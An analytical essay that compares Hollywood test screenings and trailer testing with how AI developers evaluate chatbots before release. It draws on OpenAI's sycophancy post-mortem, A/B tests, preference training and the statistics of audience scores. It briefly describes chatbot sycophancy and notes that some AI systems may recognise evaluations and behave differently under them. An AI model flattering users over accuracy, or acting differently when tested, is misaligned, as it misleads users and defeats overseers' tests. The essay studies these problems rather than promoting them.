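# Film Test Screenings and Trailer Testing as a Model for Testing AI Systems Before Release

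## What film studios and AI developers test before release

A test screening is a private showing of an unfinished or unreleased film to recruited viewers, whose reactions may lead the studio to change it. A trailer test is a survey in which people watch a trailer and say how much they want to see the film. Hollywood has held test screenings for about a century and has tested trailers systematically since the late 1970s. AI developers now run similar tests. Before they release a new version of a chatbot, they let a small group of people use it, count the approving and disapproving clicks, and compare the results with those of the current version.

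Trailer tests measure what film researchers call marketability, which is how well a film's advertising makes people want to see it. Test screenings mostly measure playability, which is how well the film satisfies the people who see it, through a questionnaire that the audience fills in right after the film. Two figures from that questionnaire matter most to a studio. The "top two boxes" score is the share of viewers who choose one of the two highest ratings, so a film scores 70 per cent if 210 out of 300 viewers do. The "definite recommend" score is the share who say they would definitely recommend the film.

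### From previews to market research

Balducci (2017), in *The Origin of the Test Screening*, doubts the usual claim that the silent comedian Harold Lloyd invented the test screening, and the dates support this doubt. Producers held "advance showings" for invited guests, mostly officials of theatre chains, as early as 1913. Louis B. Mayer was holding sneak previews in 1919, a year before Lloyd is known to have begun. In 1920 the director George D. Baker described an already established routine to interviewers. He and an assistant sat in a theatre, preferably in a small town, and noted what the audience liked and disliked in each sequence. They then compared notes and cut the scenes that had not appealed.

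Lloyd probably refined test screening and showed other people that it was worthwhile. When a preview audience showed little enthusiasm for the first of three reels of his short comedy *I Do* (1921), he cut that reel and opened the film with the second. According to the classic-film channel TCM, he remembered the result as one of his most successful two-reelers, and his team made each film on the understanding that the audience would be "the final judge". Balducci says test screenings were common by 1923.

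Test screenings stayed informal for another half-century. *Gone with the Wind* had a test audience in 1939, but a studio head could still trust his own reaction over any survey. Harry Cohn of Columbia Pictures once declared a film exactly 19 minutes too long because his backside had started to itch 19 minutes earlier.

In the 1970s, studios began to risk more money on a film's opening. Films such as *Jaws* and *Star Wars* opened across the whole United States at once, whereas earlier large productions had moved from city to city. Film researcher Kevin Goetz said in a Rutgers Foundation profile that studios then had to make the entire country aware of a film very quickly, which required television advertising, and that the money at stake created demand for more elaborate research.

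Joseph Farrell and Catherine Paura met that demand by setting up National Research Group (NRG) in 1978. Farrell was a lawyer and sculptor who had worked for the Harris Poll, a political polling agency. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Joseph Farrell dies at 76; introduced market testing to Hollywood* (2011) gives him rather too much credit, given what Lloyd and Baker were doing in 1920. The film writer Rebecca Keegan said more accurately on the radio programme On the Media that Farrell codified an existing practice and brought the methods of political polling to it. The Television Academy's *Joe Farrell, Influential Market Research Executive* (2012) lists the firm's new products, which included tests of trailers and television commercials, and "tracking" figures from surveys of how many people have heard of an upcoming film and plan to see it.

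By the early 2000s studios were spending $100 million a year on tests of films and their advertising, and the Los Angeles Times' *Audience tests* reported that Farrell and Paura had a "virtual lock" on that money. Some people in Hollywood accused the pair of manipulating data and filtering out bad news, and others saw a conflict of interest in one company serving all the studios. Studio executives answered that they treated the findings as a tool and made their own decisions.

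Goetz estimates that about 90 per cent of widely released studio films now go through test screenings, and that the average film has three. He worked for NRG for 16 years and now runs Screen Engine/ASI, which conducts such tests, so he knows the trade but also has a commercial interest in it. That average is consistent with his own record. He told Maytum (2022), in *Taste Test*, that he had worked on more than 7,000 films and more than 20,000 screenings, or roughly three per film. During the pandemic, Screen Engine built a system for watching dozens of viewers react at home, and Next TV's *Theatrical or Straight to Streaming?* reports that even films bound for cinemas now have early rounds of testing online.

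Filmmakers can leave a film unchanged after a poor reaction. In *Obsession's Test Audiences Had A Major Gripe*, El-Mahmoud (2026) recounts with approval how Curry Barker, who wrote and directed the horror film *Obsession*, kept his choice despite a major complaint from test audiences.

### The checks on a new AI model

Pre-deployment testing means all the checks a developer makes on an AI system before releasing it to users. One of the plainest descriptions of it is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that May after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had liked in testing. (Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) OpenAI sorted its checks into four kinds. The table marks which of them are reaction tests, which score a product by how people respond to it, whether through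 a rating, a vote or a return visit.

| Check | What OpenAI does | Reaction test? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Runs the model on stored sets of tasks in mathematics, coding and chat, and also assesses its personality and general usefulness | Mostly no |
| Expert spot checks | Asks experienced staff to spend time with the model and judge how it behaves | Partly |
| Safety evaluations | Looks for help given to malicious users and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide or health; for the most advanced models, also looks for serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | No |
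| Small A/B tests | Gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Yes |

In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get one version of a product and others get another. It is the closest thing in the table to a test screening, but it gives the AI developer a better comparison. The two groups use their versions over the same days, in their ordinary lives, while a studio usually compares one audience's reaction to a new cut with a different audience's earlier reaction to the old one.

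The two middling entries, offline evaluations and expert spot checks, only partly test people's reactions. An offline evaluation of coding isn't a reaction test, because a coding problem has a right answer whether or not anybody likes it. Personality has no answer key, so a person or another AI model has to judge it, and the judgement may come down to taste. Expert spot checks, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks", do depend on how people respond to the model, but these people know what the company wants from it and are looking for faults. Similarly, the film director Guillermo del Toro prefers to avoid screenings for the general public and shows unfinished work to a circle of fellow artists.

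A model that failed the main safety evaluations could not launch. OpenAI used its evaluations for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) more to track overall progress than to block a launch. The A/B test came near the end, once staff already believed that the new model was probably an improvement.

The list is dated as a description of practice in late 2026, and OpenAI began to revise it in the same document. The company said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, let behavioural faults block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and in some cases offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers.

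### Reactions as a training signal

Developers also use users' reactions to train an AI model before anyone tests it. In preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they train a model to produce the answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, prefer. OpenAI says it starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. Strictly speaking, only training on the signals that rest on people's preferences is preference training.

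Suppose a user submits a poem, and people comparing two replies mostly prefer the one that praises it to the one that points out a weak third verse. Training on those choices makes praise more likely in replies to this and other poems. People cannot compare every answer a model produces in training, so developers commonly build a reward model, a second AI model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. A reward model is one kind of simulated audience, meaning any AI model that stands in for human viewers, users or judges.

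Film and AI differ sharply in how feedback leads to changes. After a bad screening, an editor reads the report, forms a view about what went wrong and decides what to cut. In preference training, no one decides answer by answer what to change. The preferences change the model directly, including in ways nobody intended.

### What the score stands for

All these scores are proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. To fill 300 seats at a test screening, Goetz's company may need 1,400 people to confirm that they will come. The company also tracks how many invitations it takes to get one person to attend, and Goetz treats that ratio as an early sign of how hard it will be to sell tickets. The studio cares about ticket sales, but the ratio is available months sooner. OpenAI likewise describes its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful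 our model is for our users".

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. Goetz's firm may admit to a test screening only people who have seen and enjoyed at least three films from a list of twelve, which keeps out viewers who would never buy a ticket for that sort of film. An executive whose bonus depended on the test score could fill the room with fans by choosing twelve films very similar to the one being tested. The score would rise even though the film had not changed, and it would be a less reliable guide to how the wider public would react.

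A score can mislead without any such manoeuvre. If a studio shows five equally good cuts to five different audiences, one will score highest by luck, and its score will overstate its quality. Statisticians use the term "winner's curse" for this tendency of the best of several noisy scores to be too high.

A test may measure whether people like a product, whether it is good, or whether it is safe, and a product can pass one of these tests and fail another. Film research mostly measures liking. The Tangential's *Audiobook Review* (2021) observes that Goetz talks about marketability and playability and avoids calling films good or bad. Keegan's verdict on Farrell's influence was "Good for the movie business, not always perhaps good for movies." In the trade's most famous re-cut, test audiences for *Fatal Attraction* (1987) disliked an ending in which the mistress kills herself, so Paramount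 reshot it and had the wife kill her instead. The film became a huge hit, but critics complained particularly about the new final scenes.

The gaps between what people like, what is good and what is safe are wider for a chatbot than for a film. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan may be delighted with a bad reply that overlooks an arithmetic error. Accurate instructions for making a poison could satisfy the user and pass any check of correctness but still be unsafe. An A/B test based on thumbs up and return visits is unlikely to catch either fault, because the user is satisfied in both cases.

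Film studios have spent decades recruiting audiences, asking them what they like and changing films to suit them, and AI developers have begun to do something similar, faster and with far more people. The film record may help predict what happens when AI tests reward pleasing an audience, but the analogy has to be checked one part at a time. Films are made largely to be liked, and viewers can judge fairly well whether they enjoyed one, but people often ask chatbots about things they cannot judge themselves, such as whether a symptom is serious. A film also plays the same way to every audience, whereas some AI systems can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

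## How a test screening leads to a new cut

### Recruiting the audience

A test screening begins with a specification letter, in which the studio and the research firm agree on who should be in the audience. Kevin Goetz of Screen Engine/ASI gave Maytum the example of a studio that wants 60 per cent women and 40 per cent men, with further targets for age and race. The firm then adds its rule about three films from a list of twelve to keep out what Goetz calls "rejectors", such as a devoted action fan at a period romance, which also keeps their low marks out of the score. Ticket buyers select themselves in much the same way. The Ankler reports that reviewers hated *Melania*, a documentary about the American First Lady, while 89 per cent of the ticket buyers in an exit survey said they would definitely recommend it.

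Recruiters find people in cinemas, shopping malls and grocery shops. Most people who agree to come don't show up, so filling 300 seats can take 1,400 confirmations. The recruits often don't know which film they will see. *Recalling War Stories From Test Screenings* (Marich, 2022) describes how researchers told an audience in Minneapolis to expect the romantic drama *Great Expectations* and then showed it *Titanic*.

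Inviting friends would be simpler. The screenwriter John August once did this because he feared that strangers would review his unsold film online. His thirty guests made the film much better, August writes, but they wanted to like it, and most of them worked in film or television. He has also written a film that had no recruited screening at all, *Charlie's Angels: Full Throttle* (2003). The studio was afraid of leaks, and August believes the film was bad because nobody tested it. (Hoyt, in *How Audience Testing Works*, lists it among films whose makers tested them and ignored the feedback, but August is the better witness.)

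Marvel recruits viewers from a select pool for what it calls "friends and families screenings". A trade journalist defended these as vigorous tests in *'Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 2' Scores Extremely Rare 100*, a story reposted on the Mego Museum forum. But a score of 100 from that pool is hard to compare with a score from strangers.

### The questionnaire and its two scores

Before the film starts, a moderator warns the audience that the effects and sound are unfinished. The filmmakers usually attend, and they record the audience to check later which jokes got a laugh, an assistant editor at a major studio told Hoyt. Goetz's firm also measures facial expressions, pulse and skin response. Goetz explains in Chiotakis (2021), *How test audiences shaped the movies we love*, that these measurements may pick up emotions that viewers can't or won't put into words.

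After the credits, everyone fills in a questionnaire. It asks for an overall rating, whether the viewer would recommend the film, which scenes were best and worst, what was confusing and whether the ending worked. Filmmakers who can't afford a research firm can write their own. *Test screening questionnaires* (August, 2008) suggests a form that takes less than five minutes and asks where the film lagged, and when and why people got confused.

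Viewers rate the film overall as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor, and the "top two boxes" score counts those who choose excellent or very good. SIS International, a firm that sells this research, lists that score separately from "definite recommend" on its page *Movie Test Screening Market Research*. Sources differ on which answers count toward definite recommend. A note in Maytum's article says screenings are typically scored by how many viewers would "definitely or probably" recommend the film, while Hoyt's studio source counts only "definitely".

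Trade reporting supports Hoyt's source. When the distributor Neon was promoting *Origin* in 2023, it gave the trade site Deadline both scores for that film and for two of its earlier successes, and World of Reel (2023) passed them on:

| Film | Top two boxes | Definite recommend |
|---|---|---|
| *Origin* | 91 | 81 |
| *Parasite* | 91 | 73 |
| *I, Tonya* | 88 | 68 |

The second score is 10 to 20 points lower than the first, as one would expect if it leaves out everybody who answered "probably".

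Journalists often print a single score without saying which audience question it comes from. Hoyt reports that a score of 80 usually means a film is ready for the public. That is unlikely to be a "definite recommend" score, since *Parasite*, which won the Oscar for Best Picture, would have fallen short of 80 on that measure. Frank Oz, who directed *Little Shop of Horrors* (1986), recalls in Gizmodo's *Watch the original ending of Little Shop of Horrors, where everybody dies* that a film needed only a 55 per cent "recommend" for a proper release.

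### The focus group and the report

About 20 viewers stay behind for a focus group. The firm picks people of the ages and sexes the studio most wants to reach. Executives watch as a moderator asks the viewers to expand on what they wrote.

The order of written answers and group discussion matters, because people change their opinions when they hear other people's. In *Get Retested!*, the film editor Adam Lichtenstein describes a 25-person screening that went straight to open discussion. For every opinion, someone offered the opposite one, and by the end the discussion resembled a city council meeting. He recommends that viewers write down their answers immediately after the film, before anyone speaks, as commercial screenings do.

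The firm then writes a report on how hard the audience was to recruit, how well viewers followed the story, where their attention dropped and how they answered the questionnaire, with results for each age group and sex. Researchers also compare the scores with those of similar earlier films. Filmmakers can have copies of the questionnaires the same night or the next morning, and Goetz advises anyone whose film has tested badly to look past the numbers and read the comments.

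### Three re-cuts

Goetz told Maytum that, out of 7,000 films, he has advised filmmakers to leave fewer than ten unchanged.

*Fatal Attraction* originally ended with Alex, the mistress, making her suicide look like murder by her married lover. The director, Adrian Lyne, was happy with this ending until he saw it with an audience and "the movie seemed to go flat", as he told Abele in *Girl Crazy*. The producer Sherry Lansing recalled that at each of about six screenings, the audience burst into applause when the wife threatened to kill Alex. Lansing, quoted in Cheat Sheet, said Paramount's chief executive, Frank Mancuso, concluded that viewers wanted the wife to kill Alex. Lansing thought he was crazy, but the studio shot that ending, and Goetz says the scores went up 25 points.

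*The War of the Roses* (1989) is a black comedy about a divorce. In the version that tested poorly, viewers had reason to think one spouse had killed the other's dog and turned it into a meal. Goetz and his boss at the time, Joseph Farrell, told the filmmakers to add a shot of the dog wagging its tail, so that the meal became a cruel joke. Goetz says the scores "came up" but gives no figure.

Women who saw the first cut of *Hope Floats* (1998) disliked Sandra Bullock's character because she seemed indifferent to her mother's death. The filmmakers added a scene in which she finds one of her mother's dresses in a closet, holds it to her face and sobs. Marich (2025), in *Dialing In Fickle Film Audiences*, quotes the verdict that the film "played considerably stronger" at the next test, but there is no figure for the improvement.

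The only sources for all three score changes are people who sell test screenings. The *Hope Floats* story comes from a book by Goetz and Bob Levin, the two top executives of Screen Engine/ASI. Goetz told Billington (2022), in *Going behind the Scenes of the Movie Research Business*, that the firm tests 60 to 70 per cent of all films that have early previews. It must therefore also know of re-cuts that made no difference or lowered the score, but a company promoting its services has little reason to put those in a book.

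*Little Shop of Horrors* is better evidence because the account comes from its director, Frank Oz, who disliked the change. In his first version, a plant eats the two leads and destroys New York. The test audience in San Jose applauded the musical numbers until the leads died, and only 13 per cent said they would recommend the film. Oz asked for a second screening of the same cut, in Los Angeles, and got about 16 per cent. He replaced the 23-minute finale with a happy ending, and "the scores shot up because they lived", he says in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Little Shop’s’ First Ending Gets Swallowed Up Again*. The released film did only fairly well at the box office.

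### How large a change has to be

An audience of 300 is a sample, and another 300 people would have given a somewhat different score. The 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p* of *n* viewers is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 60 per cent of 300 viewers would definitely recommend a film, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure for viewers of that kind probably lies between 54 and 66. Comparing two such screenings combines the sampling error of both, which raises the margin by a factor of √2, to about 7.8 points. A studio that sees its score rise from 60 to 66 after a re-cut therefore can't tell whether the new version is better.

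This calculation assumes that viewers answer independently, but people in a cinema laugh when their neighbours laugh. They also share the same conditions, such as the projector, a late start or, occasionally, a visit from a film star. Hoyt's source had heard from a friend who was there that Tom Cruise ran into a test screening of *Mission: Impossible II*, gave people high fives and told them to enjoy the film. The score went "through the roof", so the studio had wasted its money on the test.

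Small influences matter too, because they affect so many pairs of viewers. If the correlation between any two viewers' answers is just 0.01, the variance of the score is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99 times what it would be with independent viewers, so the 300 viewers provide only as much information as 75 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 3.99, so it roughly doubles, to about 11 points for one screening and 15.7 for the difference between two.

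The value of 0.01 is an assumption, but it gives a useful second threshold for judging the changes that people in the trade have reported. Shortly before *The Bourne Supremacy* (2004) opened, its director and star thought of a new ending, which reportedly tested 10 points higher than the old one. *Deadpool 2* (2018) scored 91 and then 97 in its first two tests, according to a Hollywood Reporter story cited in *Marketing Movies*. The studio then tested two cuts at the same time in Dallas and chose the one that scored 98 over the other, which scored 94.

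The table assumes 300 viewers at each screening. For *Fatal Attraction* and *The Bourne Supremacy*, whose scores aren't public, it uses the margins for scores near 60 per cent.

| Comparison | Reported difference | Margin, independent viewers | Margin, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fatal Attraction*, old and new ending | 25 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| *The Bourne Supremacy*, old and new ending | 10 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
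| *Deadpool 2*, first and second test | 6 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| *Deadpool 2*, two cuts in Dallas | 4 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| *Little Shop of Horrors*, same cut in two cities | 3 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

Only the *Fatal Attraction* change is larger than luck would usually produce even if people in the same room tend slightly to agree. The *Bourne* and *Deadpool 2* differences are larger than luck would usually produce among independent viewers, but slight agreement of this kind could account for them. *The War of the Roses* and *Hope Floats* can't be checked without numbers, and a film that did badly partly through bad luck would tend to score higher the next time even if nobody changed it.

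The result for *Fatal Attraction* isn't certain, because a correlation of 0.03 would widen the margin to about 25 points. Lansing's memory of the earlier screenings supports it, since one odd audience might applaud a death threat by chance, but about six in a row are unlikely to. The *Little Shop* result is also supported by more than one screening. The happy ending's score is unknown, but the original ending fell about 40 points short of the bar in two different cities, which is more than any plausible margin.

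Adding screenings therefore reduces the margin of error much more than adding people to one screening. With a correlation of 0.01, a single audience of 3,000 would still have a margin of nearly 10 points, while six audiences of 50 would have a margin of about 7 with a tenth of the people. Online screenings may have a similar advantage. Goetz's firm built a home-viewing system that takes 150 to 300 people at once. If they don't influence one another, 150 of them give a margin of 7.8 points, which is better than 300 people in one cinema. But a comedy may need a full room to be funny. AI developers mostly avoid the problem of people influencing one another in their A/B tests, since users try a chatbot separately, and the tests can include far more than 300 of them.

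### Diagnosis and prescription

A test screening can produce a diagnosis, which is a finding about how viewers responded to the cut they saw, such as that they lost track of the plot in the second act or stopped caring about the heroine. It can also produce a prescription, which is a proposed change. The evidence for a diagnosis is usually much better, because viewers know whether they were bored or confused but can only guess whether they would prefer a version they haven't seen.

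Filmmakers can badly misjudge how to fix a problem found in a test screening, even when the fix seems as obvious as shortening a film that feels too long. When Phillip Noyce showed test audiences a trimmed version of the thriller *Clear and Present Danger* (1994), more people thought it was long than had thought so of the longer cut. The studio released the film at 142 minutes.

In several of the successful re-cuts, the audience's reaction revealed a problem and a professional worked out how to fix it. For example, no viewer of *Hope Floats* is reported to have asked for a scene with a dress. Viewers of an early cut of *La La Land* (2016) were confused because they didn't realise soon enough that they were watching a musical, so the director, Damien Chazelle, restored a song-and-dance number on a freeway that he had cut from the opening. Even in *Fatal Attraction*, where the applause was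 a strong hint, Mancuso had to turn it into an ending.

Viewers come closest to identifying the fix as well as the problem when they object to a single event. Test audiences for *Anchorman* (2004) didn't want the dog to die, and the filmmakers let it live. The fix for *Little Shop of Horrors* was almost as simple, though Oz tried to keep the destruction of New York as a dream sequence or behind the end credits. He gave up because the audience needed the leads to win.

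Research firms also suggest fixes. Goetz compares himself to a doctor who has to give "prescriptive orders" to fix the ending or clear up the confusion. With Billington he was gentler, and described asking a director whether any close-ups might show a character's vulnerability. He has produced about a dozen films, so his suggestions may well be good, but they rest on his experience. The 300 questionnaires support only his account of the problem. To test a suggestion, filmmakers have to make the change and screen the film again, preferably alongside the old version, as the makers of *Deadpool 2* did with their two cuts.

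Contradictory advice can also be informative. Lichtenstein thinks that when viewers flatly disagree about what to cut, the film's themes are unclear and people are supplying their own ideas. A filmmaker who settled each disagreement by majority vote, which is roughly how preference training works, would miss this.

### The dispute over testing

The director Ang Lee once told Goetz that Picasso never tested his paintings. Goetz answered that a painter works alone with materials that cost cents and can put a failed painting in a closet, while a film director works with many other artists and perhaps $150 million of a studio's money to make something meant for an audience. That is a good argument for letting the studio test the film it paid for, but it does little to show that the resulting changes make the film better, which is presumably what Lee doubted.

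The producer Tim Bevan "absolutely believes" in testing and says that the audience speaks louder than anybody else 99.9 times out of 100. He also finds that test results make editing rooms less combative. Tests of his spy comedy *Johnny English* (2003) led the filmmakers to reshoot the beginning to establish the hero better, and he reports that the scores then rose sharply.

The film critic Roger Ebert considered test screenings valid when filmmakers use them to get reactions to a rough cut, and pointed out that Billy Wilder dropped the first reel of *Sunset Boulevard* after one. But he objected to executives using screenings "as a weapon" to impose their views on directors, and he blamed the practice for countless "stupid happy endings". Ebert's objection makes Bevan's peaceful editing room look less attractive, since an argument may end because one side has a test score and the power to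 dismiss the other.

Oz's experience fits both descriptions. He told the Los Angeles Times that the studio would have hired another director if he hadn't changed the ending. He later wrote to SlashFilm, which published *'Little Shop Of Horrors' Original Ending That Test Audiences Hated*, to say that the studio hadn't forced the change and that both sides had agreed on it. He seems to have been persuaded, though he also knew he would be replaced if he refused.

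The most convincing defenders of testing are filmmakers who don't enjoy it and have nothing to sell. In a letter printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Problem Is on Paper*, a co-creator of the *Child's Play* horror series called screenings "horrible, painful, scary events" and expressed dislike for Farrell's company, National Research Group. But the co-creator also called the audiences' input "dead on" and said it had made the films play better.

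Testing also suits some films more than others. It works well for comedy because a joke that gets no laugh has failed. Rebecca Keegan told On the Media that the producer Judd Apatow uses it enthusiastically to learn whether people outside his circle find a joke funny. The food-poisoning scene in *Bridesmaids* (2011) stayed in because it tested so well. Keegan thought testing was a poor fit for *Shame*, a film about sex addiction that many people find hard to watch, and probably less useful for small art-house films in general.

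Audiences can also be wrong about a film meant to please everyone. Hoyt recounts that viewers at a test screening of *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) felt "Over the Rainbow" slowed the action. The filmmakers fought to keep the song, and it won an Academy Award.

Glenn Close, who played Alex in *Fatal Attraction*, objected to the new ending. Her research had convinced her that Alex was deeply disturbed but not a psychopath, and in CinemaBlend's *Why Glenn Close Didn’t Like The Ending Of Fatal Attraction* she calls putting a knife in the character's hand a betrayal. The extra 25 points are strong evidence that audiences preferred the new ending, but no retest could answer Close's complaint that it misrepresented Alex.

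## How trailers are tested, and how they can misrepresent the film

People in a trailer test have seen only about two minutes of the film, so their answers depend on what they guess the rest will be like.

### Who watches and what they answer

In *Ensure Viewers Know SHAFT*, the testing firm Pilotly describes how it tested a trailer for the action comedy *Shaft* (2019). It recruited 200 regular cinemagoers aged 18 to 49 who weren't opposed to action films. Participants first answered questions about their viewing habits. As they watched the trailer, they pressed buttons to show how much they were enjoying it. Afterwards, they gave their opinion of it and said whether they intended to see the film.

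Three-quarters of the 200 viewers liked the trailer, and they enjoyed the ending most. Some who didn't know the earlier *Shaft* films weren't sure they understood enough of the story to buy a ticket. Pilotly's only recommendation was to consider dropping or trimming a joke about sexually transmitted disease. The margin of error on the three-quarters figure is about 6 points. Pilotly also reports which groups liked the trailer least, including older women, but a test this size may include very few people from any one group. A group of 20 would have a margin of around 20 points.

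Someone can be interested in a film and intend to watch it, but feel no urgency because they are happy to wait until it is available at home. After the pandemic, a studio launching a large action film worried that people would do this. The testing company Swayable compared seven trailers for the film to find out which created the most urgency about going to a cinema. It also scored each trailer by how much it raised interest in the film and the likelihood of seeing it.

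The polling company YouGov measures a trailer's effect by asking the same people how likely they are to see the film before and after they watch the trailer. For *Escape from Pretoria*, a prison-break film with Daniel Radcliffe, the share who said they were likely to see it rose from 11 to 36 per cent. Some of that increase may come from the method, because people who are asked the same question again right after an advertisement can guess which answer the advertiser wants.

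Testers can avoid this problem by showing different trailers to different people and questioning each person only once. Dialsmith's *DNA of an Effective Movie Trailer* describes a study that randomly assigned 102 people to one of two trailers for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Participants moved a slider to show their moment-to-moment interest, then answered questions. This is an A/B test, but with about 51 people per trailer, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages can reach 19 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 800 people per trailer.

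### From the shopping mall to the online panel

Samples of that size were expensive when interviewers had to find people in person. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2003 that research firms had traditionally tested trailers, print advertisements and television commercials by stopping shoppers in malls, usually at weekends, about three months before a film's release. Dan Rosen, the head of research at Warner Bros., thought this produced the wrong sample, because the studio wanted to hear from people in a hurry and the shoppers who agreed to an interview had half an hour to spare.

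Shelley Zalis founded the research firm OTX to do this testing online. She argued that a studio could question more people for the same money and get a more representative sample. Kevin Goetz, then OTX's president, added that the firm could collect answers midweek and deliver them the next day. Online surveys also gave interviewers fewer chances to cheat or vary the wording of a question.

Joseph Farrell, whose company had built its business on the older methods, answered that people with slow connections might not wait for a trailer to download, that teenagers might be doing their homework during the survey, and that nothing stopped a 50-year-old from claiming to be 18. Faster connections have since resolved the first objection, but the other two still apply to any online panel. Zalis, who was selling online surveys, said that the online prediction did better whenever online and paper surveys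 disagreed, but the newspaper printed no figures for this.

Online panels have the same advantage as home screenings of whole films, since viewers can't sway one another. Studios also have more to test now. Goetz told Next TV that his current firm has moved further into testing advertisements because digital ads follow different rules from trailers and 30-second commercials.

### Which features make people want to see a film

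Smith Brain Trust's *Can a Robot Create Better Movie Trailers?* (2018) reports a study by the marketing professor Michel Wedel and colleagues, one of whom worked at Netflix. Volunteers watched comedy trailers at home or at work while software tracked how happy their faces looked, second by second, and then said which films they would watch. The study covered 100 trailers for 50 films. Trailers with more scenes made people less happy and less keen to see the film. Both happiness and the wish to watch were higher when the key scene, usually the longest, came near the end. A steady rise in happiness also went with higher takings at the box office. (The *Shaft* viewers' favourite scene came last as well.)

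The researchers used these results to build a model that cuts a trailer down to a clip of 10 to 30 seconds, and they say some of the clips persuade people better than the full trailer. The findings about trailers are less certain as advice to editors, because trailers with fewer scenes may also differ in other ways, such as having better jokes.

*The Effectiveness of Movie Trailer Advertising* (Karray and Debernitz, 2015) studied how investors, rather than viewers, responded to 140 trailers for 108 films. It measured each film's "abnormal return", the change in the price of its "movie stock" when the trailer came out minus the change expected without a trailer. The appeal of the plot, the number of scene cuts and the presence of violence, sex or humour all affected the return, but special effects didn't. A film's first trailer moved the price more than later ones did. Investors were guessing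 how the public would respond, so this is indirect evidence about what viewers want.

People who make trailers have long disagreed about how much of the story to reveal, and some prefer to be "vague and teasing". Archer-Brown, Kampani and colleagues (2017), in *Conditions in prerelease movie trailers for stimulating positive word of mouth*, give some support to revealing more. They surveyed people aged 18 to 34 who had recently paid to see a film, and found that those who felt they understood a film from its trailer were more likely to expect to like it. People who expected to like it also had stronger intentions to talk about it and buy a ticket. The pattern held in all three genres they tested. They recruited people through links on Facebook and Twitter, so the sample may not be representative, and they measured intentions rather than purchases.

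The researchers measured whether viewers felt they understood the film, so a trailer that gave a clear but false idea of it would presumably do just as well. An editor could likewise use few scenes, put the best one last and choose an appealing plot even if the film didn't exist.

### Marketability, playability and disappointment

A trailer can therefore raise marketability, the wish to see the film, without improving playability, the satisfaction of the people who see it. The difference is clearest on opening day. *Research Shuffle for Movie 'Playability'* (Marich, 2013) describes two services, CinemaScore and PostTrak, that ask cinema audiences what they thought of the film. PostTrak starts at 3 p.m. on Friday, after the trailer has had most of its effect on people's wish to see the film.

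Sources disagree on whether marketing a disappointing film is profitable. *Marketability vs Playability*, a chapter of the handbook *Guerrilla Film Marketing*, warns that good marketing now "virtually guarantees a bad film will only fail faster", because viewers tell one another on social media that it is bad. But Archer-Brown and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that marketing raises takings even when the film is poor.

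A misleading trailer can make a film's audience shrink faster and still sell more tickets. Suppose each week's audience is a fixed fraction *r* of the previous week's, so that a film with an opening audience of *A* sells *A*/(1 − *r*) tickets in total. If an accurate trailer brings in 1 million people in the first week and most of them enjoy the film, *r* might be 0.6, for a total of 2.5 million tickets. If a misleading trailer brings in 2 million and many of them warn their friends, *r* might fall to 0.4, but the total would be 3.3 million, a third more. Word of mouth would have to push *r* down to 0.2 to erase the advantage.

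These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short run favours the misleading trailer. If the film plays for only two weeks, the honest trailer sells 1.6 million tickets and the misleading one sells 2.8 million, 75 per cent more. Tom Sherak, a former head of marketing at 20th Century Fox, told the Los Angeles Times in 2003 that a film which cost $90 million to make and market could be "gone in two to three weeks".

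A misleading trailer may also lower a film's ratings. According to a long-standing theory in consumer research, people judge a product partly by comparing it with what they expected, so a good drama may get low ratings from people who came for a thriller. But expecting to enjoy something sometimes makes people enjoy it more. The three trailer studies above can't show which effect is stronger for films, because none of them compared viewers' expectations with their opinions of the film afterwards.

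The remaining evidence is mostly examples. Archer-Brown and colleagues credit part of the success of *The Hunger Games: Catching Fire* to promotional material, including the trailer, that reflected the film's themes, and say that early viewers felt the film delivered what the promotion had promised. The campaign for *Dune* (2021) was somewhat misleading. It put Zendaya's face beside that of the lead, Timothée Chalamet, but according to Brooklyn Law School's *False Promises* she appears for only about seven minutes, and fans complained online.

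### The *Yesterday* lawsuit

Danny Boyle's *Yesterday* (2019) is a romantic comedy about Jack, a musician who finds that almost nobody else in the world remembers the Beatles. In the original version, Jack meets a woman in Los Angeles, played by Ana de Armas, who complicates his love for his friend Ellie. The character was cut. Film News' *Ana de Armas's character cut from Danny Boyle's Yesterday* quotes the screenwriter, Richard Curtis, as saying that the audience "did not like the fact that his eyes even strayed", and some people decided that Jack didn't deserve Ellie. LADbible (2022) reports that these reactions came from test screenings. Curtis called it "a very traumatic cut" because de Armas was radiant, which was also why the character didn't work.

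The filmmakers cut de Armas from the film, but she stayed in the trailer. Her scenes put an attractive actress on screen, which hurt playability by making Jack less likeable but may well have helped marketability. It isn't public whether Universal ever tested the trailer with and without her. She could have been included innocently, since studios often release trailers well before a film is finished, but that doesn't explain why people still saw her in the trailer when they came to rent the film.

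Two of those people, Conor Woulfe and Peter Michael Rosza, each paid $3.99 to rent *Yesterday* on Amazon. In January 2022 they sued Universal for false advertising and asked to represent other viewers in California and Maryland. They said they had never before seen a trailer with an actor who wasn't in the film, according to the Meath Chronicle's *US judge throws out lawsuit over Ana de Armas' lack of appearance*.

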